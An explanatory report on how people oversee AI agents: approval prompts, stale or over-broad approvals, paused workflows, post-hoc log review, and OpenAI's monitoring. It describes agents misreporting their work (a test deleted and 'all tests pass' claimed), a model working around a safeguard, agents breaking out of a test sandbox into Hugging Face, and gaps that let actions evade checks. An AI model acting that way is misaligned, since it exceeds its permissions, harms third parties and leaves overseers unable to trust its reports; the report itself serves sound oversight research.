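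When the agent does get a turn, telling it about the change can stop it from going ahead. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of 36 tasks without valid authority when it was not told that something had changed, and none when it was told. When it was not told but could look up the current status, it still went ahead in 22.

Santos-Grueiro's strict policy refused some harmless writes because it voided an approval if any field of a ticket changed, including fields that the agent never read. In the accounts office, the manager would get another prompt if someone corrected a phone number on the invoice, which adds to approval fatigue.

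### One approval for many actions

Software can go beyond what a user approved even when nothing changes after the approval. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults, since fixed, in Claude Code, the coding tool Cursor and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In 12, the software did something the approval didn't cover. OpenClaw, for example, displayed a command without some of its arguments. In Claude Code, a user could approve a specific version of a plug-in but get the latest code from a branch with the same name. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change, such as a rewrite of the script the user had agreed to run. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the list is weak evidence of how common these faults are in other software.

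Developers also deliberately let one approval cover later calls, so that people see fewer prompts. *Human in the Loop*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, describes a "trust" answer that approves the current call and every later call to the same tool in that session. In its example, the user is asked to let a tool called "delete_files" remove log files from a temporary folder. If she answers "trust", the tool can delete other files later in the session without a prompt. Developers can exclude a tool from this option. OpenAI's toolkit has a similar setting that lasts for the rest of the run. If a manager gave the payment agent this kind of approval for a 40-euro invoice, the agent could later pay a 40,000-euro invoice without a prompt.

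AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource. It also advises excluding high-risk operations or asking again at intervals. Joshi adds that the harness should store these approvals where the agent can't write, because otherwise the agent could grant itself more. Bindschaedler and colleagues would reuse an earlier decision only if the policy hasn't changed, the new case matches the old one in every relevant way, and the reviewer's authority is still valid. Few payments would meet these conditions, since most invoices differ in amount or supplier.

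### Actions that finish before the answer

Pausing an agent for approval may stop less of its work than the approver assumes. Agents often do several things at once, which frameworks run as parallel branches. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, five of which can pause before an action. In all five, an action on one branch could go ahead while another branch was paused. Suppose one branch asks a manager to approve a refund while another e-mails the customer that the refund is on its way. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

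Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the pause for approval took place while the request was waiting. None of the 694 actions scheduled for later steps or placed behind the approval did. A faster approver couldn't have stopped the 577 actions, because LangGraph finishes the step before anybody can answer.

The framework creates this gap, but it matters only if the model proposes multiple actions at the same time. On three tasks chosen because they encourage this, an action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o and zero for a DeepSeek model. All four models tested are now old. In ordinary customer-service tasks, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Khan found no case in those tasks where a model proposed an action needing approval alongside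 a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o sometimes proposed two consequential actions together.

Developers can put the pause inside the tool that issues refunds, so that each refund waits for its own approval or rejection, but this doesn't hold back the e-mail. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. No action escaped in any of the 1,200 runs with this gate, but it can't stop a tool that the developer forgot to connect to it.

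### The *Auditable Authorization* study

Sometimes a rejection arrives in time and the software records it, but the action goes ahead anyway. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in the model that proposes an action, the framework that pauses and resumes it, and the workflow that routes the answer. They measured whether denied work stopped and whether approved work got finished. Both measures are necessary because an agent could do perfectly on the first by doing nothing, or on the second by carrying out every action, including denied ones.

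Deng and colleagues tested three models on 100 situations they wrote for the customer-service agent of a simulated shop. Each model went through every situation twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the rejected actions in 300 runs, but failed to finish the approved work in 7 of the other 300. In 3,300 more runs with five versions of the prompt, they finished the approved work in 3,232 (97.9%). GPT-6.1 Sol accounted for 44 of the 68 failures.

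All 3,300 of those episodes were approvals, so they don't test whether models respect a rejection. The researchers tested that with 300 rejections and 72 more under added pressure, such as an urgent delivery. The models didn't take the rejected action in any of the 372. When they failed to finish approved work, it was often because they asked again about something the customer had already settled. In one case the model had a fair reason to ask, because it had found a price difference.

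When testing the frameworks, the researchers replayed the same proposed actions and answers, so any difference had to come from the software. CrewAI blocked all 672 rejected actions but also dropped 336 of 672 approved ones. After certain pauses in parallel work, it kept the approval on record but never put the step back in its queue. Once the scheduling was repaired, it completed all 672 approved actions. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived together. These tests repeat a small set of actions under conditions chosen to expose faults, so CrewAI users shouldn't expect to lose half of their approved actions.

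Another framework, Agno, made transfers it should have stopped. In a simulated bank, a customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but Agno made the transfer anyway in all four tests with each model. This is the same problem as in the 15:00 payment example, but with a bank balance instead of an invoice. Agno also made transfers that the customer had just cancelled, because it acted on the pending approval before it processed the new message.

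The clearest cases of an ignored rejection came from public workflows for n8n, a tool for building automations out of connected steps. Deng and colleagues could compare what happened after an approval and after a rejection in 59 workflows, and 4 carried out the action after a rejection. Three of these never checked which answer the person had given. One sent a customer a reply, another queued a video, and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection path but wrote "Approved" in the status field, and changing that word to "Pending" fixed it. All four passed a check that an approval step was present.

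In this study, the framework or the workflow caused every action that went ahead against a person's decision. The models' only failures were approved tasks left unfinished. Deng and colleagues find the source of a fault by comparing the person's decision with the calls the model made, the calls the software sent on and what changed in the shop or bank. The first mismatch shows which part to repair. A company could check its payment agent in the same way by rejecting a test payment and then looking at the test account, since the approval screen will show "rejected" whether or not the payment went through.

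### When nobody answers

Developers have to decide in advance what happens to a request that nobody answers. Of the five tools for which Joshi reports this behavior, four wait indefinitely. That is reasonable if the manager is at lunch, but in an overnight run, an agent that asks its first question at 23:40 may sit idle until 9:00.

Denying the request after a time limit lets the run continue with work that doesn't depend on the action. AWS describes blocking as the typical fallback, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers of cybersecurity agents to "fail closed", which means keeping the action blocked if review times out. OpenClaw denies by default when an action needs approval and it can't reach anyone. But with a one-hour limit, six unanswered requests in a row still delay the run by six hours. Joshi therefore recommends refusing at once when the harness detects that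 nobody is watching, and telling the agent so.

Rejecting an agent's request is safe only when doing nothing is safe. If the agent has spotted a duplicate payment and asks to cancel it before 15:00, an automatic rejection lets the payment go through.

Allowing the action after a time limit, as in a veto window, lets the run continue. OpenClaw users can choose something similar for times when it can't reach anyone, allowing either every command or only those on a list. The list is easier to defend because somebody chose the commands beforehand. Allowing every command gives the agent the most freedom when nobody is there to notice a mistake. Joshi warns that, under this setting, a scheduled task could read a malicious web page and act on it with full access to the command line and the network.

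If the first approver doesn't reply, the software can escalate the request to somebody else. In Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims, the software sends a reminder after 4 hours, asks a manager after 24 and stops waiting after 7 days. That schedule suits an expense claim, but escalation won't help an overnight run unless somebody is on duty. The second person may also know less about the task, and the developer still needs to set a default in case neither replies. A long wait also makes it more likely that an approval is based on outdated information. If the manager approves a payment on the sixth day, the software should check the invoice again before paying.

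None of these defaults lets a long unattended run finish work that needs a person's decision. Joshi accepts that people will have to redesign such jobs, writing rules in advance so that the agent can finish without asking. A person then sees the individual actions only afterwards, in the log.

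## Developers who review after the agent has worked: what they do and what the record shows them

Many programmers already let agents run and check the results afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that this habit grows with experience among Claude Code users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. At the time, approval prompts were still on unless users chose to turn them off.

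Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

### Whether more interruptions mean better oversight

Interruptions would probably rise even if nobody watched more closely. A user who gets prompts can refuse an unwanted action, but once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent instead. If she objects to as many actions as before, she will interrupt more often. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Its most experienced users are also unusually active. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

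Most of the reasons people gave for interrupting Claude had little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but these figures don't measure how many did, or how much damage was missed by people who had stopped approving actions.

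Outside Claude Code, people seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The best evidence for Anthropic's view comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models could explain both changes, and an agent can still do damage while completing a task successfully. The figures show that experienced users approve actions less often, but don't establish that they catch more problems.

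### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic estimates that nearly all agent actions can be reversed. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and Claude, using the context of each call, classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests, and the context would often not have shown whether the affected system kept backups.

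Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, got a lower figure from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. Of 355,942 actions, 0.3% matched a search for commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. But such a search misses e-mails and counts the deletion of a worthless temporary folder.

Even if few actions are irreversible, many runs can contain one. The median SWE-chat session had 59 actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and they are spread evenly, 38% of runs of that length contain at least one. The true share of runs is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain kinds of work. At the same rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once every two runs, which is too seldom to tire anyone. But the software would have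 to recognise those actions.

### Interviews with 17 developers

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Twelve used agents daily, and thirteen had been programming for at least seven years.

The researchers sort the developers' oversight into four kinds of work:

- **Control in advance.** Developers limit the agent before giving it a task, for example with a list of things it must never delete.
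- **Planning together.** They draft a plan with the agent and divide the work into small pieces.
- **Monitoring.** They watch the agent work and step in if necessary.
- **Review afterwards.** They read the code, run tests and ask for repairs.

The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so their answers naturally fit those stages. They rarely watched their agents work and noticed trouble mostly from signs such as an unusually long run. This is consistent with the share of Claude Code interruptions that involved slow or excessive work. Stepping in didn't always help. One developer found that an agent that had gone off track stayed off track, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

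This makes it harder to take Anthropic's interruption figures as a sign of close attention. But the interviews took place before Anthropic collected most of its data, and these developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. People may watch a two-hour run more closely, or they may do something else while it runs.

Participants talked most about the work of reviewing afterwards, which they found hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out where to make a very small change, something like a font size. When a reviewer asks the agent to fix one mistake, it may also change other parts of the code, so she has to review everything again. Each repair can therefore restart *d*, the term in the timing condition for the time it takes to decide that something is wrong.

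Some developers still read every line of code that would go into a larger system, though they let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Others judged the agent's plan instead of its work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes and the agent's explanation. When they didn't know the technology, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

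Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Some products also encourage developers to judge the plan, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* recommends approving it as a whole because people tend to care most about the overall strategy. But agents in SWE-chat abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had announced. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of the work. A developer who approves a plan and later reads a matching report may therefore wrongly conclude that the agent followed the plan.

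### What an agent's own report leaves out

The final report in a SWE-chat session mentioned 9% of the agent's actions on average. A summary has to be short, so this is not a fault in itself. But in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code, reports were almost as complete as in other sessions, so a reader can't treat a less complete report as a sign that the code will need changes.

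In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information readers miss when they rely on agents' reports. They gave agents 37 programming tasks, generated 4,799 questions about what had happened, and had AI models answer them from different parts of the record.

| What the reader could see | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
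| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked. A supervisor could therefore have learned nearly everything by asking, but only if she knew what to ask. In one task, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error when some users next visited the site from another device. It left the problem out of its progress reports, so a supervisor relying on them would not have known to ask about it.

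The questions came from the full record, which gives an advantage to readers who have it, and the readers were models rather than people. Still, readers with the full record scored 36 points higher than those with reports, even on questions that two models both judged useful to a supervisor. Listing more events in the reports wouldn't necessarily close this gap. When a report had mentioned something too vaguely, adding another brief mention without evidence made no measurable difference, but adding the evidence did.

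Agents' reports on their work also contain errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 SWE-chat reports with the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). It also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its work to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked it to update was not updated.

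An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the records. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer with little time should start with the reports that claim completion.

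Agents seldom cut corners and then report the job as done, at least on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests in which 14 agent set-ups each had 12 chances to do so. Most never did, and Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding tools from OpenAI and Google, did it twice. The jobs had one-line instructions and a few files. In a long session, an agent has more chances to mistake a partial result for a finished one, even if it takes no shortcuts.

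### What a usable log contains

Any action log records actions, inputs and results, but a reviewer also needs to know who authorised each action and what state it left behind to reconstruct a run. The harness should record all this during the run, because a log the agent writes from memory is only another summary.

The record has to give the exact *action* and *input*, because "Ran the tests" could mean all of them or one. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent ran a code checker but filtered its output down to a single line, which gave only the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. A reviewer could discover the filtering only from the exact command.

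The record has to link each result to the action that produced it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, treat a tool call without a confirmed result as proof only that the agent attempted the action. The record also has to show where a result came from, even when the result is a success. In one of their demonstrations, an agent reported that its checks of an outside service had passed, but the answers were stored copies and the agent had never contacted the service.

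To judge whether the agent was authorized to act as it did, the reviewer needs the user's instructions, any later changes to them and the permissions in force at the time, because a user who approves a goal hasn't approved every way of reaching it.

The *resulting state* is the easiest to overlook. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. A reviewer could not have learned this from a log entry marked "completed" unless the entry also identified the running version.

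In an invented example, an online shop's software sometimes refunds a whole order when a customer returns one item. At six in the evening, a developer asks an agent to fix the bug and goes home. The shop has 213 automated tests, which are small programs that check whether its code behaves correctly.

| Time | Action and input | Result | Authority | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:02 | Run all tests | 212 pass; "refund matches returned item" fails | Request to fix refunds | Old code, 213 tests |
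| 18:09 | Edit the refund code | File saved | Same request | New code, 213 tests |
| 18:10 | Run all tests | 212 pass; the same test fails | Same request | No change |
| 18:14 | Delete the failing test | File deleted | None recorded | New code, 212 tests |
| 18:15 | Run all tests | 212 pass | Same request | No change |
| 18:16 | Save the project as version 58 | Version saved | Same request | Version 58, 212 tests |

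The agent then reports, "Fixed the refund calculation. All tests pass." The tests do all pass, so a developer who trusts passing tests would accept the work, even after checking the last test result in the log. To catch the deletion, she has to notice that there were 213 tests at 18:02 and 212 at 18:15, then find what happened in between. Deleting the test may have been sensible if it was out of date, but the agent had no permission to decide that and didn't mention it.

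At nine the next morning, she can restore the test from an earlier version in a minute. But if the shop releases new versions automatically at eight every evening, it will have overpaid customers all night, believing the problem was fixed, and may not get the money back.

A developer who looked through the list of changed files would also have spotted the deleted test. But that list wouldn't help in a real SWE-chat session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, in which the agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. The code doesn't show whether tests were run, so only the log could show that the agent hadn't run any.

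### Finding the important decision in a long record

Sun and colleagues tested whether AI models could find the important entries for a user. In one test, they took 100 real SWE-chat sessions and cut each off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. A model had to identify the decision and cite the entries that proved it. In another, the model had to find five changes planted in each of 100 software projects. With these changes, the code no longer did what its documentation described, but it still passed all the existing tests.

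Eight models took both tests twice, once with the original material and once after a program had organised it. For a session, the program grouped the user's requests with the agent's actions and replies, and kept the original entries. For a project, it linked related pieces of code to the relevant documentation. The program used no AI, so this step couldn't introduce a model's mistakes.

| Test | Original material | Organised material |
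|---|---|---|
| Real sessions: share in which the model cited a correct entry | 34–55% | 37–61% |
| Planted changes: score for locating them, from 0 to 1 | 0.17–0.51 | 0.23–0.61 |

Every model improved on both measures, but the best still missed a great deal. Three of the models did worse on longer sessions, citing a correct entry in an average of 67% of the shortest third but only 42% of the longest third. Organising the longest sessions raised the 42% to 53%. Sun and colleagues examined these three models' remaining failures on real sessions and found that the model had been shown the relevant entries every time but had not identified them as important.

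As in *ReplayRCA*, the models knew there was something to find, so Sun and colleagues also mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that didn't. With organised material, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that contained such a decision and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two groups.

Even GLM-5.3 would raise many false alarms. If one session in 20 contained a decision worth raising, then out of 1,000 sessions the model would correctly flag 27, miss 23, and wrongly flag 152. A person would have to open between six and seven flagged sessions for each real find, which could bring back approval fatigue in another form.

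The models ran with reasoning off or set low, so they could probably do better. Sun and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so it is unknown whether a developer would review better with the organised material. They also didn't compare logs with agents' summaries.

Checking what an agent claims seems easier than searching for what it left out. Yang and colleagues built a detector that takes each claim in a report and looks for support in the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when asked to find unfaithful claims without this method. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got less reliable results using an older model to check claims against logs. It accepted 66 of 99 claims, while a human reader accepted 36.

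A claim checker can also assess a claim correctly and still miss the problem. In the refund example, it could correctly accept "All tests pass", but it would find the deleted test only by checking the claim that the refunds were fixed.

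## OpenAI in 2026: from reviewing finished runs to stopping work in progress

Coding agents at OpenAI produce far more runs than the staff could read. In March 2026, the company described an AI monitor that reads them instead. The monitor has access to what the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. It reviewed each run within 30 minutes of the run's end and passed serious cases to people.

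By then the monitor had been operating for five months and had covered tens of millions of runs, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI keeps for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model steadily pursues a hidden aim. About 1,000 reached a moderate level, many of them because OpenAI's staff had deliberately provoked the agents. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, or about 46 a week, which is few enough for people to read every one.

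Software reads nearly everything, but it is still unclear how many problems it recognises. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. But employees report only what they notice, so this comparison can't show how many problems both they and the monitor missed.

The 30-minute window also started only when the run ended. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a 20-minute task, the monitor reviews it within 40 minutes. If the task lasts ten hours, the same action may go unreviewed for 10 hours and 20 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that a faster monitor would be more useful for security and might eventually check actions before they happen.

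### Acceptable steps and an unacceptable outcome

OpenAI soon had a model for which that delay mattered. It had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and in May announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that when a limited group of staff used the model, it behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. The company had restored limited access several weeks before publication, so the pause came before July.

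Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it also published a code contribution, which outsiders copied before OpenAI could withdraw it. In another, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain the solutions. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, but the model continued with steps that the safeguard didn't detect and told the user it was working around the block.

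OpenAI concludes that each step in a run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. This is the best argument for reading whole runs, and it applies even when the agent isn't trying to get around any restrictions.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to plan cover for the summer holidays and approves each of its actions. The agent reads the team's calendars, then opens the sick-leave records to see who might be away for longer. It combines both in a spreadsheet and asks to share the holiday plan with the team. Each request is reasonable on its own, but after the fourth, the whole team can read about their colleagues' illnesses. The manager would refuse to share the spreadsheet if she remembered what had gone into it. Someone who reads the run from the beginning can see that it includes the sick-leave records.

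An approver could have this context too. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught more malicious requests when they saw the earlier steps, so the argument is about how much of the run an overseer reads, and she can read the earlier steps before an action as well as afterwards. But going back to the start before each approval greatly increases the reading. In a run of 59 actions, the median in SWE-chat, the approver would read 1,770 entries instead of 59. With 1,000 actions, she would read 500,500. In practice, either a person reads the whole run once at the end, or a model follows it throughout.

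OpenAI chose the second option. Its new monitor watches the run in progress and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The monitor still has to recognise the problem before the last step. In the holiday example, nothing is wrong until the sick-leave records are in the spreadsheet, and the next step is to share it.

Longer sessions are also harder to monitor. Three of the models in Sun and colleagues' study found the important decision less often in longer sessions. OpenAI's agents similarly got worse at remembering their instructions as a run went on, and the company trained them to do better.

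To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, without giving a figure, and that staff judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. The low rating is fair for the damage done, but it doesn't reflect the harm a similar miss could do if the command worked. OpenAI had also used these failures to write its new tests, so the tests can't show how well the monitor recognises new kinds of failure.

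### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published this account, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had meant the test environment to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, released in August, gives dates for the signals the company received and the decisions its staff made. The table counts from July 11, when the agents first breached Hugging Face's systems. Clock times are in UTC.

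| Date | Signal at OpenAI | Decision | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision to stop | 46 days before |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 days before |
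| July 5 | A shared internal service has failed, an alert follows, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | Responders take the service offline | 6 days before |
| July 7 | None reported | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations | 4 days before |
| July 11–13 | None reported | None; agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | 5–6 days after |
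| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | 8 days after |
| July 20 | Responders find stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI makes the connection, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation | 9 days after |

OpenAI made the connection 55 days after its staff first saw something wrong. Hugging Face's systems were still intact for the first 46 of those days. Once the agents could run commands there, they gained administrator-level access to several systems in less than 13 hours. Someone who read the logs once a day could have understood everything and still been too late, so the best chance to prevent the harm came in the weeks before the breach.

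### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

In those weeks, OpenAI had both records and alerts. On June 27, responders traced the alert to the right evaluation and saw that its agents were using a shared internal service in ways nobody had intended. They saw this in time to intervene, but the run was allowed to continue.

OpenAI reports this advice without giving a reason. One likely reason is that ExploitGym measures skill at attacking computer systems, so an alert about attack-like behaviour can look like a sign that the test is working. To recognise a real problem, a responder had to know which systems the agents were supposed to attack and notice that they were attacking others.

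The response on July 5 was much firmer. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50, and a rebuilt version of the service was online at 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the service's developer the next day. But this work mostly repaired a damaged service. The agents still tended to look for such weaknesses, and within about a day of the evaluations resuming on July 7, agents had reached the public internet again.

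OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' messages to one another at that point, or see why they mattered. But the June 27 responders had identified those messages, and another team had seen them in May. The argument for reviewing the whole run applies to these people as much as to an approver, because each of the three signals had a tolerable explanation on its own and nobody with the power to stop the evaluations had considered them together.

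The June 27 decision only partly explains the breach. Stopping that one run would not have prevented it, because later runs of the same evaluation caused it using a different weakness. OpenAI would have had to suspend all such evaluations until somebody understood the behaviour. The company accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also reports no alert of its own between the return of the evaluations and July 19, a period that includes the whole breach. Its records were detailed enough to reconstruct the agents' actions to the minute later, but nobody was reading them at the time. The monitoring it had described in March concentrated on coding agents, and its high coverage of those runs gave no protection in ExploitGym, which was a research evaluation.

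On July 19, the first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The next agent action in OpenAI's timeline came at 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Pausing the runs before then would have prevented everything listed after the alert.

Even then, nobody suspected a connection with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which also found the address of an OpenAI system. Both companies' records served as an audit trail that helped establish who had broken in, but far too late to prevent the breach.

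### Two tests in hindsight

OpenAI says its later monitoring system, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also has an automated check called auto-review, in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions before they run, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments on some of the runs involved, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

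Both are the company's own tests on an incident it had already studied closely. People who know how an attack went can adjust a monitor until it detects that attack, but it may still miss a different one. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the same systems would have raised alarms about harmless ExploitGym runs, which involve attack-like behaviour by design. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the systems can distinguish a real incident from a harmless run.

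The first claim is also weak because a page sent more than a day ahead would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI's staff had an alert 14 days ahead and let the run continue.

How far the second claim holds depends on what happens after a check flags an action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check catches 90% of dangerous actions and that each result is independent. If the software only blocks the action and lets the agent try again, an agent that makes ten attempts gets at least one past the check 65% of the time. If the first flag stops the whole run, an agent that needs ten dangerous actions almost never completes them. Real results wouldn't be independent, because an agent can learn what the check overlooks. But an agent's persistence makes a check much less effective if it only blocks actions, and gives it more chances to catch the agent if it stops the run.

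OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for these evaluations because it wanted to measure the most the models could do, and safeguards that prevent hacking would have interfered with the measurement. Auto-review wasn't running, so the incident doesn't show that it fails. OpenAI couldn't run the same test with all its safeguards on. It would need a check that allows attacks on the assigned target and blocks attacks on anything else. A check that asks the user to confirm might not work either, because an evaluation may run for hours with no user present.

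### Pausing unless someone clears the alert

OpenAI announced new rules on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the monitor identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

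Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop a run, whereas the June 27 run continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents' next listed action.

The rule still depends on people. Approval fatigue could return among those answering pages, especially if a pause would hold up expensive work. The word "conclusively" sets a high standard, but the person on call decides whether the evidence meets it. In its technical report, OpenAI says it is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page. Every approval system must either stop or continue when its approver is away, and this change would make stopping the default.

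The two limits together allow an hour between the monitor's first sign of trouble and a pause. At the earlier example's rate of 6 actions a minute, an agent takes 360 actions in that time. An hour is much less than the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face, but much more than the minute in which a cleanup agent could empty two recycle bins. The hour also starts only when the monitor notices something, which may be well after the action.

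The August rules also expanded what OpenAI monitors. It had previously concentrated on internal deployments and its main runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it monitors all use with tools.

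To keep this affordable, OpenAI monitors in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces, and send suspicious cases to larger, more expensive AI investigators. These read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. By October, cases passed through four automated layers before a person became involved, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

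Monitoring still adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the agents that OpenAI monitors, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. The company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. If it monitored half of the compute used to run its models, for example, the overall increase would be 10%.

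That 20% is a lot for reading logs but little compared with approval, which can leave an agent idle for most of a session. It doesn't include what is lost when work is stopped. In August, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

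### The rule's first serious test

On September 20, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began investigating 3 minutes later, and the run stopped about two and a half hours after that.

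Detection had improved a great deal since July, and a person responded almost immediately. But the run continued for about two hours past the 30-minute limit. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both report that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed. In the timing condition, much of the delay had moved from *d*, the decision, to *s*, the time needed to stop the agent.

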